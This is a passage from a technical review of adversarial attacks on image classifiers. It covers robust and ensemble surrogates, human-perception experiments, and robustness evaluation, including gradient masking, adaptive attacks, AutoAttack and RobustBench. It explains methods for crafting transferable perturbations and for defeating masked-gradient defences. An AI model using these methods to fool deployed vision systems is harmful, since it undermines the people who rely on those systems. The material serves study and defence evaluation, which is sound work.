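In the earlier illustration, averaging over models shrinks $n$, the part of the gradient peculiar to one model. It leaves unchanged $s$, the part that all models share, and $u$, the part that comes from a shared dataset. Adversarial training can also shrink $n$, because responding to accidental patterns that a small change can exploit does little to reduce the training loss. If it cut the squared length of $n$ from 8 to 1 without changing $s$ or $u$, the cosine between the gradient and $s$ would rise from 0.32 to 0.58. Averaging would require eight ordinary models trained on the same dataset to reach the same cosine.

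But $s$ includes fragile patterns that ordinary models share. Suppose these patterns make up half of its squared length, and heavier adversarial training removes them as well. The cosine with the original $s$ then falls back to 0.32, no better than for one ordinary model. These invented numbers illustrate how a little robustness can improve transfer to ordinary models and a lot can undo the gain.

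An ensemble of ordinary models keeps whatever patterns its members share, including those too faint for people to notice. A robust model keeps patterns that survive small changes, whether or not ordinary models use them. Robust models are therefore better at producing recognisable perturbations, while ensembles are better at exploiting fragile weaknesses that many models share. Like averaging over models trained on one dataset, adversarial training can leave $u$ in place.

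Entanglement would give a robust surrogate a further advantage. If one ordinary network uses a dog's nose and another uses its fur, a robust network that responds to the whole head responds to both. An attack on the robust network would then change both parts, while an ensemble attack needs several models to do so. No experiment described here measures how many ordinary surrogates a robust one replaces, and Springer and colleagues did not test ensembles.

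### How many images does a network call a dog?

A robust network might also produce clearer perturbations because it assigns fewer images to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class and measured how widely the resulting images varied.

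Their main measure is the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of the perpendicular directions that best describe their spread. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 1 and nine have a variance of 0.01, the ratio is about 1.2.

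CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy. It was about 10 for the dataset's photographs of a single class, and another measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the same photographs. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where the ratio was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the "class" was a string of meaningless letters.

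Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial perturbations. If the images that a network classifies as cats spread through nearly the whole space, some of them must lie very close to any photograph of a dog. An attack then needs only a small change, which doesn't have to include anything cat-like. They call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

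They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust network. The samples rarely resembled the class, as four of the networks illustrate.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio | What the samples looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
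| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable for these three classes |

So an attack that starts from noise can still fail to look meaningful even when the network is considerably robust. Starting from a photograph is easier, because the attack can build on shapes that are already there. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

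The samples from the ordinary network have a participation ratio of 3,060. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, so this measure hardly distinguishes the samples from the noise they started from. This shows that a tiny change turns almost any noise image into a confident "cat". But the ratio describes only the images the search found, not all the images the network accepts. Strictly, that full set has 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%.

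The starting point also complicates a second result, that the distance from noise to the set grows as the participation ratio falls. If the search stops almost at once, the distance is small and the samples keep the noise's high dimension, so the two measurements are bound to be related. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that networks far from noise images by this measure were also far from photographs, which makes the distances more relevant to real attacks.

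The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which may explain some of the improvement in their samples. On photographs they classify correctly, robust networks typically assign the right class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. To reach 90%, a sample therefore has to score higher than a typical photograph does on a robust network, but it can score lower than one on an ordinary network.

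### Are photographs a fair stand-in for human perception?

For their comparison with people, Salvatore and colleagues measured how much the photographs in a dataset vary, not the full range of images that a person would call a dog. People also recognise dogs in drawings, in photographs with altered colours and through heavy static. A fair comparison would sample that full range in the same way as the network's, by starting from noise and changing it just enough for a person to see a dog.

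A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. It starts with uniform noise that has 3,072 independent values and adds dog pictures whose own participation ratio is 10. Contrast here means the standard deviation of the pixel values, and the calculation ignores the limits on brightness.

| Contrast of the dog relative to the noise | Participation ratio of the combined images |
|---|---|
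| Twice as strong | 16 |
| Equal | 40 |
| Half as strong | 230 |
| A quarter as strong | 1,490 |

Adding slightly grainy photographs to the human set would not close the gap, because light noise has little effect. But if people can confidently recognise a dog at half the contrast of the noise, the same search would give a ratio of about 230 for people, close to that of the most robust networks. Drawings are harder to include, because their lines and blank areas vary in ways that few photographs do.

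The figures of 10 to 20 are therefore probably too low for human perception, and robust networks may be more like people than the comparison suggests. Ordinary networks are still very different from people, because they confidently classify images in which the researchers could see only noise.

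## Do these perturbations change what people see?

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until networks label it "cat", then shows it to a person. The person might see only a dog with a faint grain, which is no evidence that the grain means anything, because people notice random noise too. If told that a computer mislabelled the picture, the person might guess that the wrong label was "cat", which suggests that the pattern has something in common with cats. The perturbation has changed which object the person perceives only if they actually see a cat. Several experiments measure a weaker effect than this, a slight bias towards "cat" when people have to choose an answer.

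### A glimpse of a perturbed image

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues carried out the first thorough test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of familiar classes: dog and cat, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they optimised one targeted perturbation to make ten convolutional networks label a cat "dog", for example. They limited the perturbation size to 32/255, which was large enough for people to notice on the screen but generally too small to change their answer given unlimited time. They kept only the perturbed images that fooled all ten networks, and these also fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time.

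The human eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a person would miss it near the edge of an image even if networks depended on it. The researchers therefore put a "retinal layer" in front of each network. This layer blurs each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, using measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack computes its gradients through the blur, so it gains little from detail that the eye would lose.

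Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a person looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. Masks interrupt the brain's processing of the image. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Under these conditions people make mistakes even on unperturbed photographs, so a small influence on perception can show up as a change in accuracy. The short display also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, and the networks have no such feedback.

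To check whether the perturbations caused mistakes only by making the images harder to see, the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down. Flipping keeps the size of every pixel change but breaks the match between the perturbation and the object. The flipped perturbations changed the two outside networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). Cohen's *d* was 0.66, which means the gap was about two thirds of the standard deviation of people's error rates. Not everyone showed the effect. Accuracy was lower with upright perturbations in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes they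 saw.

Flipping is an imperfect control because an upright perturbation can blur the object's own edges, while a flipped one mostly falls elsewhere. So the researchers added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and ask whether it was a dog or a cat. Damage to the aeroplane's outline gives no reason to prefer either answer. People still chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

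These trials are the best evidence in the experiment that the perturbations gave people usable information about the target class. They don't show that anyone saw a dog, because a person who glimpses something unclear and must say "dog" or "cat" may be swayed by a hint of fur without seeing either animal.

### Removing the time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the original team, later raised several objections to the first experiment, including that 32/255 is larger than the usual limit on perturbation size and that the perturbations might hide important parts of the object. When they repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 new participants and no time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of images with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Since people had plenty of time to look, some of the original effect may have come from obscured detail. They also republished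 the first experiment's data as their own Experiment 1, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the effect seen with brief displays.

Their new experiments used budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose based on the object alone. Six networks served as surrogates. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of choices that matched the networks' predictions, minus 50% and averaged over the four budgets.

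| The two versions | Participants | Excess over 50% | A possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks, and less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the cat |
| An image perturbed towards a new class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | The unmirrored version looks more distorted |
| An image perturbed towards one new class, and towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd (which omelette looks more like a cat?) |

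The last comparison is the most convincing. The researchers showed the same pairs of images but asked in some blocks which image looked more like a sheep and in others which looked more like a chair. People's choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had merely preferred the clearer or the more distorted image.

The effect on people is very small at the lowest budget. With changes of at most 2/255, people in this last experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network outside the ensemble agreed on 85.3%. If each viewer either detected the relevant pattern and answered accordingly or guessed at random, people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. A slight influence on every trial could also produce the 52%. With hundreds of participants, the researchers could distinguish this bias from chance, but it would be hard to notice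 in any one person.

Participants also made few errors naming the object when they saw the perturbed images one at a time, even with a budget of 16/255. The experiments therefore show that people are sensitive to the same patterns as the networks, and in the same direction, but not that the patterns change which object people see.

Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable gain from the retinal layer, which had seemed important in 2018. They suggest that people and networks both respond to complex statistical regularities in natural images. This fits the view that attacks transfer between models because different learners pick up the same patterns from similar data. However, the researchers optimised each perturbation to keep working under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, because participants used different screens. Averaging over such changes can itself make patterns more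 recognisable, as earlier sections described.

### When people do see another object

Attacks on adversarially trained networks have much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, separately attacked four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with perturbations of length 1, 3 or 10. They perturbed photographs from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and participants then picked one of nine labels. The researchers recruited 119 people and adjusted the results for random button presses.

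Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly changed people's answers, even at a length of 30. Perturbations of the same length from the network trained at length 3 changed them much more. In untargeted attacks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. In targeted attacks, people named the target class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The disruption was similar at display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an unusually short glimpse.

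The researchers also tried blending each photograph with a faint real photograph of the target class, keeping the total change within the same length. This had no effect on people's answers at lengths up to 30. Changing the photograph along the robust network's gradient is far more effective for the same amount of change, because it alters shapes that are already there.

People were still more resistant than networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second ResNet-50 with the same kind of training. Compared with the network adversarially trained at length 3, one trained at length 1 had much less influence on people, and one trained at length 10 was slightly less efficient.

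### The budgets on one scale

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the perturbation, while the two earlier experiments limited the change to each pixel value. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change, which puts them on a common scale:

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077 \approx \frac{20}{255}$$

A perturbation with a per-pixel budget of 32/255 has a root-mean-square change of at most 32/255, and probably somewhat less.

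| Surrogates | Root-mean-square change | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary networks | At most 32/255 | Two labels, 63 or 71 ms, masked | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Six ordinary networks | At most 2/255 | Pick one of two images, no time limit | 52% of choices matched the networks |
| One ordinary network | Up to 20/255 | Nine labels, 200 ms | Almost no effect |
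| One adversarially trained network | 20/255 | Nine labels, 200 ms | 60% named the target class |

So the perturbations that made people see another animal were not necessarily larger than those in the 2018 experiment, but they could be more concentrated. If a perturbation of length 30 changes only a quarter of the pixel values, all by the same amount, each changes by about 40/255. An attack can therefore redraw a dog's face and leave the background unchanged, which is harder under a per-pixel limit.

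Smaller perturbations from the robust network also had some effect. Gaziv and colleagues report that people chose the target class more than 10% of the time from a length of about 9, or a root-mean-square change of 6/255. That is within the length of about 12 that the common budget of 8/255 allows, so this budget may be enough to change what people see in some photographs, if the attacker uses a suitable network. (Whether the original label is still the right one for such an image is a matter for a later section.)

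The last two rows can be compared reliably because only the network's training changed between them. The second and third rows don't show that ensembles influence people while single ordinary networks don't, because the two experiments used different tasks. Choosing between two nearly identical images is a very sensitive test, and a perturbation that shifts those choices by two points would probably have no visible effect on someone naming a clearly visible dog from a list of nine animals.

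### Guessing what the machine answered

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could predict a network's mistakes. It mostly used "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or television static but receive confident labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". The researchers told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess its label. Given the network's label and a random alternative, participants chose the network's label 74% of the time. When they saw 48 labels at once, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. When the researchers just asked "What is this?", 90% did.

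Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these last two figures measure how many people agreed with the network, not how often they agreed with it. Zhou and Firestone counted a person as agreeing if they matched the network on two or more of the 48 images, and also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. Someone guessing at random would match it on one image on average, and about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing under this method. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network gave the same answer.

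| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, with a random alternative label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
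| Objects with adversarial textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance throughout, as Zhou and Firestone had found, but in the 48-label test they disagreed with the network on nine images out of ten. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like one.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple clues to eliminate unlikely labels. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the alternatives are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also involve one. Across ten images with competing labels like these, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

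The researchers picked these alternatives by hand to suit each image, so a lower score was almost inevitable. Still, the network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including these alternatives, and was over 99% confident in its answer. The images gave the network enough information to settle on one class, while people could only narrow down the possibilities. Agreement also depended on the kind of image. When the researchers made new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, people did no better than chance at matching them to the networks' labels.

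Zhou and Firestone distinguished looking *like* something from looking *to be* it, and did not claim that people literally see the objects in these patterns. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label and can't express the difference. They also doubted that people could decipher very faint perturbations spread over a whole photograph, the kind that most transfer research uses. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. People can often find some resemblance between an adversarial image and its label, but usually not enough to identify the class without help.

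Researchers disagree more sharply about transfer. Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack is visible, robust and transferable, its images will tend to look like the target class to people. Dujmović and colleagues tested a similar idea with 20 fooling images, for each of which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label well above chance when the alternatives were random labels, but slightly below chance when they were competing labels. Two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

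So a pattern can fool many networks without fooling people, as one would expect if models share sensitivities that people lack. But the researchers selected images on which networks happened to agree, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimising images against ten networks would have made them more convincing to people. Fooling images also lack the shapes that an attack on a photograph can build on.

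### Are better models closer to people?

Networks have become much more accurate since these experiments began, which might have brought their weaknesses closer to human ones. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for this trend in 283 models in *Adversarial Alignment*. For each model and each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest untargeted perturbation that changed the model's answer. They compared this perturbation with a map, collected from people, of the parts of the image that matter for recognising the object. An animal's face usually scores highly on these maps. They defined a model's adversarial alignment as the average correlation between its perturbations and the human maps.

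More accurate models needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but attacks on them matched the human maps less well (rank correlation −0.53). For example, a model with 79.0% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38 with the human maps, while one with 89.6% accuracy had an alignment of −0.15. Attacks on the second model tended to fall outside the parts people consider important.

These figures describe where an attack changes the image, not what the change looks like, so meaningless static over a monkey's face would score better than a clear drawing of a cat in the background. No one viewed the attacks and reported what they saw. Linsley and colleagues found that attacks on vision transformers matched human maps less well than attacks on convolutional networks did. Yet when Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations on both kinds of network with a budget of 16/255 and asked people which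 image looked more like the target class, people clearly preferred those from transformers (*d* = 0.91). These findings may only appear to conflict, because a perturbation can resemble the target class without covering the most important parts of the original object.

Linsley and colleagues also showed that the trend can be avoided. They trained 14 networks with a penalty for relying on parts of the image that people consider unimportant. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other model, and generally had to be larger than without the penalty.

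*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a broader comparison by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, scored 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found little connection between how closely a model resembles people and how well it resists attacks. Some of the benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure its accuracy on difficult images. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average score explained.

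| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain activity | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult images | 19.4% | 2.3% |

Some individual benchmarks were more closely related to robustness than the averages were. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found the closest relationships for benchmarks involving texture, including how the early visual cortex responds to it and whether a model names an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. This suggests that only some human-like properties go with robustness. The perturbation budgets were also far smaller than those in most of the human experiments, so these results don't predict what people would see in a successful attack.

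*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reports a more direct test of robust models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

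On pictures made so that two classifiers would disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed. A single classifier could still have scored about 86% if it had divided up the images as people do, but none did much better than the others. That 86% is roughly how well the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer.

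Results from 17 other robust models avoid this difficulty because the researchers had not used those models to make the pictures. The models often agreed with individual people (67.3% of the time on average), but less often than people agreed with each other (81.3%). This is compatible with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, because an attack on a robust network can produce an image that people see as a cat even if the network and people disagree about many other images.

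### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared people's responses to single-model and ensemble perturbations at the same budget, which would directly test whether attacks on many models look more meaningful. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues left open whether the ensemble was crucial to their result. They perturbed one cat image towards "dog" using ensembles of one to ten networks and a budget of 32/255, and judged that it looked less like a dog with fewer networks. But this was a single image, already rather dog-like, and no participants rated it. In Menn and colleagues' study, participants recognised perturbations averaged over 270 networks, but only a network labelled the single-network perturbations.

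Researchers could reuse the design that Veerabadran and colleagues used to compare transformers and convolutional networks. They could perturb each photograph towards the same class twice, once using one network and once using many, and ask people which version looks more like that class. The two versions should have the same root-mean-square change as well as the same per-pixel limit. Training the ensemble's networks on separate datasets would control for the peculiarities of any one dataset.

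The experiment would need to be large if the effects are as small as those at 2/255. Suppose that, in separate tests against a control image, people pick the single-network version 52% of the time and the ensemble version 54%. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 9,800 trials for each kind of perturbation, if the trials are independent. For each kind, about 100 people would need to judge 96 pairs each. Veerabadran and colleagues have already run experiments close to this size.

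## What does a transfer test reveal about a model's robustness?

A transfer test can prove that a model makes errors within a perturbation budget, but not that it makes none. If the model misclassifies a perturbed image that is within the budget and whose original label is still correct, the error is real, whichever surrogate the evaluator used to find it. If the model classifies the image correctly, another perturbation of the same size might still fool it.

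### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can measure this by trying every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so a single image has up to about $10^{3780}$ versions. An attack tries at most a few thousand of them and can miss one that fools the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

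The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows how loose such a bound can be. Its accuracy was 86.0% against perturbations transferred from a normally trained copy, but 45.8% against a white-box attack. An evaluator who tested it only with the transferred perturbations would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 40 points.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this overestimate a model's "obscurity" to an attack. They repeated the original evaluations of several defences, then ran a stronger attack with the same perturbation limit (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet).

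| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Upper bound after the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% |
| Removing perturbations with a denoising network (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |
| Transforming the image at random (ImageNet) | 36% | under 1% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | just under 47% |

They also describe a model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

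Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a proof shows, for 40 of 100 images, that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model, and attacks fool it on 45 others. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 40% and 55%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs where they are available, but note that most proof methods need a network designed for them and that a proof covers only the images checked.

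A failed transfer attack is stronger evidence of robustness when other models share more of the model's weaknesses. The evidence is probably weakest at small perturbation budgets, where Crawford and colleagues found the largest share of model-specific attacks. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations show that it can also be misleading at 8/255.

### Scoring each image against every attack

An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly before any attack and every attack fails on it.

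| Attack | Images on which it succeeds | Accuracy under this attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Transfer | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| Search without gradients | 1, 7 | 80% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

The average of the three accuracies is 70% and the lowest is 60%, but the evaluator has already found errors on seven of the ten images. The right figure is 30%. If $c_a(x)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then

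$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c_a(x)$$

The left side uses the most effective attack for each image, while the right side uses the single most effective attack across all images. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left side. In this example, the transfer attack looks weaker than the white-box attack, but only the transfer attack succeeded on images 5 and 6. Without it, the estimate would be 50%.

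The 30% describes the model's errors, not the success of an attacker who has to pick one attack for each image.

### When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can do everything a transfer attacker can, including training a surrogate. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best transfer attack. If transferred perturbations fool a model more often than a white-box attack does, the evaluator has not found the best white-box attack. The cause may be a simple mistake, such as stopping after too few steps, but it is often gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients the attack needs without removing the model's errors.

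For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 116, 117 and 118 all become 112. Since a tiny change makes no difference to the output, the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But adding 4 to 117 gives 121, which rounds to 128, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 16. An attacker can compute a perturbation on the same network without the rounding step, where the gradient is useful, and much of the perturbation's effect will remain after rounding.

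In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all described as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They reduced accuracy to 9% for the defence that cleans CIFAR-10 images with a generative model. Uesato and colleagues got below 10% with a different method, so the result doesn't seem specific to either attack.

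Besides black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, Athalye and colleagues list four signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a clear case of the last sign. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. One ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with that budget, and the researchers concluded that the usual cross-entropy loss was giving the attack poor gradients.

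A model can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise into a network.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator changes to suit the defence. For the rounding defence, Athalye and colleagues would run the network forwards with the rounding in place, but compute the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough to follow over many steps. For a defence that transforms images at random, they average the gradient over many random draws. For a defence that runs a long optimisation on each image, they rewrite the problem so that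 the gradient doesn't have to pass through the optimisation.

Uesato and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. Their attack picks a random pattern $v$ of plus and minus ones and compares the loss on two slightly different images:

$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the size of the trial change. Averaging $g$ over many patterns estimates the direction in which the loss changes. Because $\delta$ is not infinitely small, the comparison can detect a jump like the one from 112 to 128, which an exact gradient misses.

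Most researchers can't design a new attack for every defence they read about, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for a small perturbation that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

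One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss, because cross-entropy can fail for a trivial reason. Take the scores from the start of this report, 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for ship, and multiply them by 100. The predicted label stays the same for every image, but the probability of "cat" falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero. Croce and Hein use the difference of logits ratio instead:

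$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is −0.4 for the scores 5, 3 and 0, and multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than ten points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

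AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate a model's robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe gradient masking in networks that contain none of the usual causes, such as JPEG compression. A randomised ensemble of these networks kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

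### What RobustBench records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defences that scores every model with AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10, 38 CIFAR-100 and 30 ImageNet models from the leaderboard's per-pixel tracks, which limit the change to each pixel to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It took another 20 CIFAR-10 models from a track that limits the total length of the perturbation to 0.5. The 98 CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the main track had no newer entries in mid-2026.

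*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest credible bound. The second figure matters when an adaptive attack has beaten AutoAttack, and readers should use the lower of the two.

Running the AutoAttack suite changes results even for adversarially trained models. Reznik and colleagues tested RobustBench's ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Eleven of the models were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. These differences can change rankings. One convolutional network was more accurate than a small transformer under projected gradient descent (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

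### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that appeared to match or beat the best models on RobustBench without adversarial training. Attacks on it produced pictures that people could recognise.

The first is to show the network several versions of an image at once. The defence shrinks each CIFAR image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the results and stacks them with the original. It also adds noise and makes small random changes to the position, contrast and colour of each version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new first layer that accepts the whole stack, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

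The second idea is to combine predictions from the network's intermediate layers. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. When they attacked the final layer of an ordinary network, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. An attacker would therefore have to change the predictions from many layers at once.

To combine the votes, they designed a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each voter's highest score from all of that voter's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the second or third highest score when the voters are layers of one network. Suppose an attack has fooled one of three voters. The fooled voter gives "dog" 0 and "frog" 20, while the second gives them 5 and 1, and the third gives them 6 and 2. A plain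 average favours "frog", 7.7 to 3.7. After the subtractions, the scores for "dog" are −20, 0 and 0, and those for "frog" are 0, −4 and −4. The medians are 0 and −4, so CrossMax picks "dog".

The table gives the reported accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a budget of 8/255.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with stacked images | 41.4% | 25.0% |
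| The same, with layers voting | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Three networks, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best RobustBench entry at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

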